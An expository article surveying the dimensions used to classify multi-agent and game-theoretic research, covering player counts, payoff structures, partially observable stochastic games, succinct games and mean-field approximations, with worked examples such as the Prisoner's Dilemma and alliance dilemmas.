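# Game-theoretic dimensions for classifying multi-agent research: players, payoffs, observability, time and states

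## The list of dimensions and the formal model behind it

Multi-agent research studies situations where several decision-makers, such as programs, robots, companies or people, act in one environment and each one's result depends on what the others do. The field takes most of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, so it calls every such situation a game, even an auction or a busy road junction. Researchers usually sort games by the number of players, whether their interests conflict or align, what each player can observe, how long play lasts, and whether the possible situations are separate and countable or vary continuously. These distinctions matter in practice. For example, some algorithms provably find sound strategies for two-player poker, but the proof does not apply to three or more players.

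Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) list these properties as seven axes in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of what DeepMind's Game Theory and Multi-Agent team was working on.

| Axis | Question it answers | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | How many decision-makers are there? | 2, more than 2, many, infinite |
| Players | Who are they? | agents, agents plus humans |
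| Payoffs or incentives | Do their interests conflict? | competitive, mixed-motive, cooperative |
| States | What kind of set do the situations form? | discrete, continuous |
| Time | How does play unfold? | one-shot, repeated (iterated), extensive-form, infinite |
| Observability | What do players know when they act? | perfect information, imperfect information |
| Inspiration | Where do the ideas come from? | game theory, evolution, sociology |

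Gemp and colleagues made the list to organise one team's work. They introduce it with the words "several axes including" and do not claim that it is complete. It has no row, for example, for what the players know about the rules or for whether the agents train together under central control. They note that a single project often varies along several axes at once. Their simulated soccer, for instance, combines continuous control of humanoid bodies (56 joint torques at every instant), teammates who share a goal, and an opposing team with the opposite goal.

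The "inspiration" row describes the researcher rather than the game, and the "agents plus humans" row describes who plays, which can change without changing the rules. The time row mixes lengths of play ("one-shot", "repeated" and "infinite") with the extensive form, which is a way of writing down a game, even a one-shot game. The remaining distinctions are properties of the game itself and are much older than the list.

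### Where the distinctions come from

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory as a field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They wrote it to treat basic questions of economics and arranged much of it by the number of players and the type of payoff. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. The chapter titles in the LibraryCat catalogue go from zero-sum games with four players to games with five or more, and then to "general non-zero-sum games" on page 504. The section headings that the Mathematical Association of America reprints from the material on three-player games include one on perfect information, the case in which players move one at a time and each knows every earlier move.

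The payoff axis took its present three-part shape later. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, objected that dividing games into zero-sum and non-zero-sum singles out one extreme, pure conflict, and lumps the opposite extreme together with everything in between. Schelling instead plotted each outcome of a two-player game as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down. In a game of pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. Every other game has at least one pair of points that slopes down and at least one that slopes up, and Schelling named these games "mixed-motive". "Mixed" describes a player's relation to the other player, who is both partner and competitor; the player's own preferences may be perfectly clear.

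In Schelling's example, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, the game is pure conflict. If both win when they get off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both win when they meet, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another, the game has mixed motives. The players, choices and information are the same in all three versions, which is a good reason to treat payoffs as a separate axis. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) still use Schelling's three classes as their taxonomy in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*.

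### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Formally, a player is a decision-maker with its own payoff function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The player prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and the numbers must reflect everything it cares about, including fairness or another player's welfare if those matter to it. A strategy, called a "policy" in machine learning, is a rule that specifies what the player does in every situation it can distinguish, including situations that never come up.

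A sharing game in *Representations of Games*, a section of an online AI textbook, shows the difference between an action and a strategy. Andy and Barb have two identical items to divide. Andy proposes to keep both, to share them one each, or to give both away. Barb then accepts or rejects the proposal, and if Barb rejects it, neither gets anything. Andy has three strategies, one for each proposal. Barb chooses once, between two actions, but has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies, because a strategy must include a response to each of the three possible proposals. Together they have 3 × 8 = 24 combinations of strategies.

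One can write this game in two ways. The extensive form is a tree. Each internal node belongs to a player or to chance, its branches are the possible moves or chance events, and each leaf gives a payoff for every player. If a player cannot tell certain nodes apart, those nodes form an information set, and the player's strategy must pick the same action at all of them. The normal form is a table that leaves out the order of moves and lists each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. For the sharing game, this table has 3 rows and 8 columns. Formally, a normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that takes the whole combination of strategies as input.

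A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the sharing game, suppose Andy proposes to keep both items and Barb's rule is to reject that proposal and accept the other two. Both players get nothing, and Andy could get one item by proposing to share, so this is not an equilibrium. If Andy proposes to share and Barb's rule stays the same, each gets one item and neither can do better alone, so this is an equilibrium. It depends on Barb's rule of rejecting a proposal that Andy never makes. There is another equilibrium in which Barb's rule is to accept anything and Andy proposes to keep both items. Andy can't do better, and Barb gets nothing whether the proposal is accepted or rejected, so neither gains by switching.

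The most famous normal-form game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. In the version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the table looks like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even if players can randomise between the two actions. Each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

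Schelling's diagram shows that the Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed-motive. Going from (1, 1) to (3, 3) makes both players better off, so the line between those points slopes up. Going from (0, 5) to (5, 0) helps A and hurts B, so the line between those points slopes down.

### One model with a component for each dimension

A table of payoffs has no room for a changing world or for partial knowledge of it. The model that most multi-agent learning research uses for those is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein published its standard form in 2004, and it is still in everyday use: *SLICR* (2026), a paper on guiding multi-agent learning with logical formulas, starts from their model and adds labels to the states so that the formulas can refer to them. Notation varies from paper to paper. Becker and Sunberg (2024), in *Bridging the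 Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, build a POSG from ten components. Arranged so that related ones stand together, they form this tuple:

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, b_0, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{Z}, r, D, \gamma)$$

- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of players.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $b_0$ gives the probability of each state at the start.
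- $\mathcal{A}$ contains a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each player $i$.
- $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the players take the joint action $a$, one action each.
- $\mathcal{O}$ contains a set of possible observations $\mathcal{O}^i$ for each player, and $\mathcal{Z}^i(o^i \mid s, a, s')$ is the probability that player $i$ receives observation $o^i$ after that transition.
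- $r^i(s, a)$ is player $i$'s reward.
- $D$ is the number of time steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, weights the next step's reward relative to the present one.

Play starts in a state drawn at random from $b_0$. All players act at once, the world moves to a new state, each player receives a reward and a private observation, and the cycle repeats. In a hand of poker the state would include the order of the whole deck, while a player's observations would contain only that player's own cards, the face-up cards and the bets. A player never gets to condition on the state directly. Its policy $\pi^i$ maps the history of its own actions and observations to a probability for each action, and its objective is the expected discounted total

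$$U^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{D} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the players together. The Nash condition carries over unchanged: for every player $i$, and for every alternative policy $\hat{\pi}^i$, $U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \geq U^i(\hat{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i})$, where $\pi^{-i}$ means everyone else's policies.

Most of the axes in the DeepMind list now correspond to restrictions on particular components.

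| Axis | Component | How the values arise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | $\mathcal{N}$ | count its members |
| Payoffs | $r^i$ | the same function for everyone: cooperative; $r^1 = -r^2$: two-player zero-sum; no restriction: general-sum |
| States | $\mathcal{S}$ | a finite or countable set, or a continuum |
| Time | $D$, $\gamma$, with $\mathcal{S}$ | one step; many steps in a single state; many steps through changing states; no last step |
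| Observability | $\mathcal{O}^i$, $\mathcal{Z}^i$ | observations that identify the state, or that leave several states possible |
| Agents or humans; inspiration | none | |

Several well-known models are special cases of the POSG. With one player, it becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent with imperfect sensors. Becker and Sunberg note that a POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a method built for POMDPs cannot find the equilibrium of a game like rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable player loses. If several players share one reward function, the result is a decentralised POMDP, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines by the single extra condition $R^1 = R^2 = \cdots = R^N$. Full observability constrains only the observations. For two-player turn-based games, *Reward Objectives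 for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) defines it as the condition that every observation corresponds to a unique state.

"General-sum" is a broader term than "mixed-motive". A general-sum game has no restriction on how the rewards are related, so the class formally includes zero-sum and common-interest games. A mixed-motive game must contain both some conflict and some shared interest.

Written as the tuple, the Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, one state, two actions per player and one time step. The reward functions are the table above. The transition function and $b_0$ are trivial because there is only one state. The game counts as fully observable for the same reason, since a player cannot be wrong about the state. But it does not have perfect information, because neither player knows the other's move when choosing. An observability axis with only two values does not distinguish full observability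 from perfect information.

Suppose the two players now meet 100 times. To model what game theorists ordinarily mean by a repeated game, one has to change both $D$ and $\mathcal{Z}$, so that each player observes the last round's moves. If the observations stay empty, neither player ever learns what the other did, and a strategy such as "cooperate until the other player defects" cannot be written down. The rewards don't supply this information by themselves, since in this model a player learns its own reward only if the observation contains it. A familiar label such as "repeated game" can therefore fix several axes together, even though they are separate in the notation.

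### Trees and state-based games

Game theorists mostly use the tree, and machine-learning researchers mostly use the POSG. Becker and Sunberg list the ways the two models differ on the surface. Players move one after another in a tree but simultaneously in a POSG. A tree has payoffs only at the leaves, while a POSG also gives rewards along the way. In a tree, the modeler specifies directly which nodes belong to the same information set, whereas a POSG derives what players can distinguish from the observations they receive.

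Both models can represent simultaneous moves and turn-taking. A tree represents simultaneous moves by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other inside an information set. A POSG represents turn-taking by including whose turn it is in the state and giving the waiting player a single dummy action. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) made the correspondence precise in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*. "Unrolling" a POSG, which means writing out every possible history of play as a path, produces an extensive-form game. Conversely, every extensive-form game can be produced by unrolling some POSG, provided that players never forget what they knew and can keep track of time. Kovařík and colleagues argue that the exceptions matter little in practice, because no game that people actually play against each other can break those conditions.

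Unrolling loses information, however, because an information set records only which nodes the player about to move cannot tell apart. It does not record what the other players learned in the meantime, or whether everybody saw a card turned face up. Kovařík and colleagues show that one cannot in general recover this information from the classical tree. Their variant, the factored-observation stochastic game, splits each player's observation into a public part and a private part. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, separating the two is important for making games like poker and Hanabi tractable. The choice between tree and POSG is therefore partly a matter of taste, but an algorithm that relies on public information needs the richer description.

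### Four games on the axes

Heads-up poker is poker for two players. Hanabi is a card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to build a shared score. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The version here is "no-press", which means players cannot communicate.

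| Game | Players | Payoffs | Observability | Time | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | competitive | perfect information | alternating turns | discrete |
| Heads-up poker | 2 | competitive | imperfect: the opponent's cards are hidden | alternating turns within a hand, many hands in a match | discrete |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | cooperative | imperfect: a player's own cards are hidden | turns in rotation | discrete |
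| Diplomacy (no-press) | 7 | mixed-motive | imperfect: the board is public, current orders are not | simultaneous orders, many rounds | discrete |

Poker and Hanabi both have hidden cards, and two-player Hanabi differs from heads-up poker mainly in its payoffs. This difference reverses what a player wants to do with private knowledge. Schelling argued that secrecy is valuable in pure conflict and revelation in pure coordination. A poker player bluffs, while a Hanabi player tries to convey as much as possible with each hint. Hanabi also doesn't fit neatly into the division between public and private information. With three players, two of them can see the third one's cards and know that they both can, so Kovařík and colleagues describe this information as public among a subset of the players.

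The Diplomacy row takes some judgement. Gemp and colleagues describe the game as "simultaneous move, extensive-form", which is consistent if "extensive-form" means a sequence of rounds with hidden orders. The payoff entry, "mixed-motive", is more debatable. Under common scoring rules the seven players divide a fixed total, which makes the game competitive by the strict definition, like chess. Yet Gemp and colleagues call finding a mutually beneficial joint plan crucial to winning, and two powers that work together can both do better at the expense of the other five. The entry describes the relationship between any two players, which a fixed total shared among seven barely constrains.

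## Number of players

The number of players is treated as a separate dimension partly because a third player makes alliances possible. Two players who compete for a fixed total can never both gain, whereas two allied powers in Diplomacy can. The DeepMind overview by Gemp and colleagues gives this dimension four values, each of which involves a different kind of problem: 2, more than 2, many and infinite. "Many" begins roughly where the payoff table gets too big to fill in. "Infinite" is an approximation in which no single player has any effect on the rest.

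### How the payoff table grows

If each of $n$ players has $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions, and the table needs a payoff for every player in each one. That makes $n \times m^n$ entries. With 21 actions per player, the numbers are:

| Players | Payoffs in the table |
|---|---|
| 2 | 882 |
| 3 | 27,783 |
| 4 | 777,924 |
| 7 | 12,607,619,787 |

The number of payoffs also depends on the number of actions. A game with seven players and two actions each has only 7 × 2⁷ = 896 payoffs, about as many as a game with two players and 21 actions each. So there is no fixed number of players at which a game starts to have "many" players.

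The last row of the table is a real case. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) studies a "meta-game" built on Diplomacy, in which each of seven players picks one of 21 trained programs to play on its behalf. The payoffs are win rates. Storing the full payoff table would take about 50 gigabytes, which is manageable. Filling it in would be much harder, because a reliable win rate takes about 150 simulated matches for each combination of programs, or roughly 270 billion matches in total.

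Their algorithm, ADIDAS, samples payoffs only as needed. It starts with every player choosing uniformly at random, which is the equilibrium of a modified game where players get such a large bonus for randomness that the payoffs stop mattering. It then lowers the bonus in stages. At each stage it samples joint play, estimates how much each player could gain by deviating, and adjusts the strategies to shrink that gain. In the Diplomacy meta-game, the estimated gain fell below 0.03 within 100 iterations, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. There is no proof that ADIDAS always reaches an equilibrium, because its sampled estimates are biased, so the evidence for it comes from experiments like this one. The meta-game, with its 1.8 billion combinations, is also tiny compared with Diplomacy itself, where the orders of all seven powers can combine in around 10⁴⁵·⁸ ways in a typical movement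 phase.

Games with more players are harder to solve partly because they are larger, and partly because the equations for an equilibrium stop being linear once there are three players. With two players, the expected payoff of a player's action is an average weighted by the probabilities of the opponent's actions. With three, the weights are products of two opponents' probabilities. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013) recounts John Nash's early example of a three-player game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. No procedure that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the payoffs can produce that equilibrium exactly. By contrast, every two-player game with rational payoffs has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities.

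### What a third player adds

Two-player zero-sum games have a special property, the minimax theorem. If $A$ is the table of the first player's payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies (probabilities for each action), then

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y = V.$$

In a finite two-player zero-sum game with value $V$, the first player has a strategy that secures at least $V$ on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes no more than $V$ on average. Neither needs to predict the other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that this guarantee has no general counterpart for three or more players. Programs can still play such games well, as one did in six-player poker, but without this guarantee.

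Suppose three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5, and the last one standing wins. The gladiator whose turn it is must attack one of the others. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one loses strength equal to the loser's. Whoever survives the first fight has a strength of at most 2, so the gladiator who stayed out of it wins the second. The first to move therefore can't win but decides who does. If 4 attacks 3, then 5 wins, and if 4 attacks 5, then 3 wins. Game designers call this kingmaking. The mover's payoff is the same either way, so it gives no basis for predicting which of the others will win. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, if one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other.

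Even games without hidden information become harder to search with more than two players. Chess programs rely on alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result because one side would never allow them. The standard method for more players, Maxⁿ, assumes that each player maximises its own payoff. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that alpha-beta pruning no longer applies to Maxⁿ. An alternative called Paranoid search assumes that all the opponents form a coalition against the player to move. This reduces the game to a two-player zero-sum one, but the assumption is often false.

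Opponents may want to form coalitions but fail to do so. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They fix the behaviour of all but two players and look at the game between those two. It is a dilemma if each prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to cooperating alone, but also has a reason to defect. The reason can be greed (defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff) or fear (mutual defection is better than cooperating alone).

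In their Matching game, three players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. If all three agree, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose that player C stubbornly chooses 0. The game left for A and B is:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **A chooses 0** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

A and B do best as a pair when both choose 1, which leaves C with nothing. But if only A chooses 1, A is the odd one out and gets nothing. Choosing 0 is never worse for A and sometimes better, and the same goes for B. When Hughes and colleagues simulated simple gradient-based learners in this position, both ended up copying C and getting 1/3, unless they started in the alliance. In the reverse game, Odd One Out, the player whose action differs from the other two wins everything. The dilemma there comes from greed, and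 both learners ended up with nothing.

To see how common such cases are, they generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them. That figure depends on how they drew the games, and a game counted if any of the 11 behaviours they tried for the stubborn player created a dilemma. Still, the result shows that the problem can arise without contrived payoffs.

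Hughes and colleagues also tested a longer game, Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on each turn a player either gives away one of its own chips or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners split a payoff of 1. Two players who swap chips get 1/2 each, but independent learners learned to discard everything and got only 1/3 each. Hughes and colleagues then let agents offer each other contracts, which the environment enforced whenever two offers matched. Two agents with contracts reliably formed an alliance and shut out a third agent without them. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair. A later version replaced strict enforcement with a penalty for breaking a contract, and alliances still formed, although the agents gave away fewer chips. The contracts solve the trust problem by changing the rules, so these results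 don't show how agents could build alliances without an enforcer.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports similar behavior in Diplomacy itself. Its program, SearchBot, sometimes keeps attacking potential allies when only joint action could stop another power from winning. This may be due to limited search rather than distrust. SearchBot considers only a sample of the possible orders, and in some of these positions no order in the sample could have prevented the loss.

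The label "zero-sum" is less informative for games with more than two players. Any game can even be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player whose payoff offsets the total of the others. The label also leaves open what a good strategy should achieve. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) argues that standard equilibria are not always the right target in multiplayer games and develops algorithms for symmetric games that aim for an equal share instead.

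### Structures that keep large games manageable

Most large games that people care about have some regularity, so we can describe them without listing every payoff. Researchers call a game succinct if its description is much smaller than its full payoff table. Four kinds of succinct games are common.

In a *graphical game*, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of a few neighbours. Kearns and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2001, give the example of salespeople who compete only with those in adjacent regions. Suppose 100 players stand in a ring, each with two actions and two neighbours. Each player needs a table of 2³ = 8 payoffs, so the whole game takes 800 numbers, whereas the full table would take about 10³². If the network is a tree, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium efficiently. Starting from the outermost players, each player passes its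 neighbour a list of the pairs of strategies that could be part of an equilibrium. Once the lists reach the root, strategies are chosen from the root outwards. On some other networks, the problem is not easy even when each player has few neighbours.

In a *polymatrix game*, each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, this reduces the number of payoffs to $n(n-1)m^2$. ADIDAS uses the same idea as an approximation, repeatedly estimating the game between each pair of players while the others follow their current strategies.

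In an *anonymous game*, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. A driver's travel time, for example, depends on the number of cars on the road and not on who owns them. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) expresses player $i$'s payoff as a function of its own action and a vector of counts. Players may still have different payoff functions, since one driver may hate delays more than another. If they all have the same function, the game is also *symmetric*.

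Here is what each structure would save with seven players and 21 actions:

| Structure | Payoffs to specify |
|---|---|
| None | 12,607,619,787 |
| Anonymous | 33,843,810 |
| Symmetric | 4,834,830 |
| Graphical, two neighbours each | 64,827 |
| Polymatrix | 18,522 |

The Diplomacy meta-game is symmetric, so it has only 888,030 distinct line-ups of programs. Simulating them all would still take over 100 million matches, and ADIDAS needed less than 2.5% of those.

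Games with short descriptions can still be hard to solve. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-complete in polymatrix games, and *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proves a similar hardness result for anonymous games. Correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' choices, are easier to find. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), an algorithm can compute them in polynomial time for succinct games in general, as long as a player's expected payoff can be computed efficiently from the short description.

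### Mean-field games

In a symmetric game with thousands of players, even the counts become unwieldy. Mean-field games replace the other players with a distribution, which gives the share of the population in each state at each moment. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these games in 2006, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines did so independently the same year. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, names two key assumptions, homogeneity (all players have the same dynamics and payoffs) and anonymity (the others affect each player only through their distribution).

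One can look for an equilibrium like this:

1. Guess how the population will be distributed at each moment.
2. Hold that guess fixed and compute the best strategy for a single representative player.
3. Work out what distribution would result if everyone used that strategy.
4. If it matches the guess, stop. Otherwise revise the guess and return to step 2.

Write $\mu$ for the sequence of distributions, $\Lambda(\pi)$ for the sequence that results when everyone follows policy $\pi$, and $V(\mu, \pi)$ for the expected total reward of one player who uses $\pi$ while the population follows $\mu$. An equilibrium is then a pair $(\mu^*, \pi^*)$ with

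$$V(\mu^*, \pi^*) = \max_{\pi} V(\mu^*, \pi) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^* = \Lambda(\pi^*).$$

The first condition is optimality and the second is consistency. Step 2 is an ordinary one-player problem, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that an unmodified single-agent algorithm inside an outer loop is enough, and that the computation required does not depend on the size of the population.

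Vasiliadis (2019), in *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods*, explains the idea with a standard example. Many professors must attend a meeting that starts only when 75% of them have arrived. Each chooses a target time, but traffic and weather shift the actual arrival. Each professor incurs separate penalties for arriving after the scheduled time, arriving after the actual start, and waiting for the meeting to begin.

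For example, suppose each cost is 1 per minute and chance shifts every arrival by up to 10 minutes in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. If the professors expect the meeting to start $T$ minutes late, their best target is $(2T - 10)/3$ minutes after the scheduled time. The meeting starts 5 minutes after their shared target, when three quarters of them have arrived. So if everyone expects a punctual start ($T = 0$), they aim to be 3.3 minutes early, and the meeting starts 1.7 minutes late. If they expect that delay instead, it starts 2.8 minutes late, then 3.5, and so on towards 5. If they expect $T = 5$, they aim for exactly the scheduled time, and the meeting starts 5 minutes late, as expected.

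Here each round closes a third of the remaining gap. Laurière explains that the loop typically converges when it is a contraction, meaning it brings different guesses closer together. In other games the loop can fail to converge. Common remedies are to average over past rounds or to add a bonus for randomness, similar to the one in ADIDAS.

### How good the approximation is

Real populations are finite, so one player could gain by deviating when all $N$ players use the mean-field strategy. This gain is usually given as order $1/\sqrt{N}$, a rate that Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace back to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. The main reason is sampling noise. At the moment when 75% of professors are expected to be present, the actual share typically differs by about 4 percentage points if there are 100 professors and by about 0.4 if there are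 10,000.

This rate has conditions. Rewards and transitions must not jump when the population changes slightly (mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity), and play must not amplify small deviations. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out the second condition. For a game with $H$ steps, they bounded the possible gain by a quantity of order

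$$\frac{H^2 (1 - L^H)}{(1 - L)\sqrt{N}},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly a small change in the population at one step carries over to the next. If $L$ is below 1, disturbances fade and the bound behaves well. If $L$ is above 1, it grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Yardim and colleagues showed that this growth is sometimes real and not just a weakness of the proof. They built a game in which half the players start on the left and half on the right, and whichever side has a small majority tends to attract more players. In an infinite population, the sides stay balanced and the equilibrium is to act at random. In a finite population, chance creates a small imbalance, which grows about fivefold every two steps until everyone is on the same side. A player could then gain an amount proportional to $H$ by deviating from the mean-field strategy. Avoiding this takes a population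 of order $2^H$, or about a billion players for 30 steps.

They found a similar problem in games without a last step. For a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.71, there are games where the error shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, increasing $N$ to a million reduces that bound by less than a fifth. These are worst cases that many applications avoid. If the population affects only the rewards and not how players move between states, deviations don't compound in this way. But a large $N$ does not by itself justify the approximation.

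A game with infinitely many players is not always easier to solve than a finite one. Yardim and colleagues proved that solving it can be PPAD-complete. Efficient methods need further conditions, such as a contraction or monotonicity, which roughly means that players do worse where there are more of them.

Later work relaxes some assumptions and sharpens the guarantees. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow players to differ somewhat and obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt{N} + \alpha + \beta$, where $\alpha$ measures differences in dynamics and $\beta$ measures differences in rewards. Adding players shrinks only the first term. Most earlier guarantees hold on average, so a few players may still have much to gain by deviating. Djete and Touzi prove bounds that hold for every player at once under stronger continuity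 conditions, and for a growing part of the population under the usual ones. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which applies the approach to thousands of agents, obtains a $1/\sqrt{N}$ bound with a factor of $H^2$, but only by assuming a limit on how far errors compound.

In some games, the players differ too much for a model that treats them as homogeneous. Laurière describes variants with several distinct populations, with a network of unequal connections, and with one "major" player, whose influence doesn't vanish however large the crowd becomes. A major player could be, for example, a government that sets a tax for millions of people. Such a game can be counted as having either infinitely many players or two sides, so no single entry on the list describes it.

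### What counts as one player

A player is a decision-maker with its own payoff function. This definition makes it easy to count the players in chess, but several other cases are still hard.

A team whose members have the same payoff function can count as one player if they can share what they know and coordinate their random choices. Otherwise it should count as several, because its members make separate decisions, and this can matter even when their interests are identical. Suppose two football teammates each run left or right while a defender guesses a side. They succeed if they run to the same side and the defender guesses the other one. A single player controlling both would send them left or right together at random, and succeed half the time. If each teammate has to randomise alone, the best they can guarantee is a quarter. With a secret signal before the move, they can again succeed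 half the time. If one of them also wants to score personally, their payoffs differ, and the team counts as several players even if its members can coordinate. Hughes and colleagues add that fixed teams still avoid one problem of many-player games, because nobody has to choose allies. The distinction also affects computation. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that even games between two teams of two can be PPAD-complete.

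Nature, such as a shuffled deck or a change in the weather, has no payoff function, so it belongs in the game's chance events and transition probabilities. A farmer who chooses crops under uncertain weather is therefore playing a one-player game. If the farmer doesn't trust any forecast and plans for the worst weather within some range, the weather mathematically becomes an opponent whose payoff is the negative of the farmer's, and the game has two players. The analyst has raised the count by choosing a more cautious standard, even though the world is the same. Paranoid search lowers the count by merging several opponents into one.

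If a hundred copies of one language model each negotiate for a different customer's benefit, there are a hundred payoff functions and a hundred players. If they all work on one project with one goal, they resemble the football team. In both cases the copies share a policy, and the payoffs don't determine who could deviate from it. The Nash condition changes one player's strategy while holding the others fixed, but a developer who retrains the model changes every copy at once.

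The difference can reverse the conclusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two players who choose separately end up with 1 each. A developer who must give both copies the same policy and wants the highest total makes them cooperate, so each gets 3, and randomising wouldn't improve on that. For large populations, the same contrast separates mean-field games from mean-field *control*, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes as one planner for the whole population. Choosing between the two models requires knowing whose payoff is at stake and at what level someone chooses the policy, not just that the weights are identical.

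Agents may also come and go, like drivers on a ride-hailing app. The standard model fixes the set of players at the start, but it can still be used by listing everyone who might ever take part and adding an "absent" state in which a player's actions do nothing. The formal player count then includes all potential drivers, but the accuracy of a mean-field approximation depends on how many are active. With $N = 10{,}000$ active drivers, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.01, but with 12 it is 0.29, and each driver's decisions noticeably affect the others.

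This fix requires a list of possible participants in advance. If agents can create new agents, the set of players depends on the strategies they choose. When an agent launches fifty copies to do its work, the copies count as new players if they have goals of their own. Otherwise, they only increase how much the original player can do.

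## Payoff structure: competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive settings

Researchers usually label payoffs competitive, cooperative or mixed-motive. Heads-up poker and Hanabi are easy to label, but many other games are harder, partly because the classes have two common definitions that don't always give the same label, and partly because the mixed-motive class contains nearly every game.

### Definitions by amount and by direction

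Some definitions classify settings by payoff amounts. A setting is cooperative if the players' rewards are identical and competitive if they sum to zero. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025), for example, classes everything in between as mixed-motive.

Other definitions use only the direction in which payoffs change. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines pure common interest as a situation where any increase in one player's payoff comes with an increase in the others', and pure conflict as one where it always comes with a decrease. Schelling expresses the same idea with upward and downward slopes.

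Suppose two flatmates are choosing between a quiet evening, a film and a party. Ann's payoffs are 3, 2 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 9 and 10. They rank the options in opposite orders, so the game is pure conflict if classified by the direction of their preferences. But the totals are 3, 11 and 10, so it is not a constant-sum game. If Ben can pay Ann 2 to watch the film, Ann ends up with 4 and Ben with 7, and both prefer that to a quiet evening. Dafoe and colleagues note more generally that a way to transfer payoffs can create common interest when the payoffs are not perfectly negatively correlated. A payment cannot create common interest in a two-player constant-sum game, because one player can only gain what the other loses.

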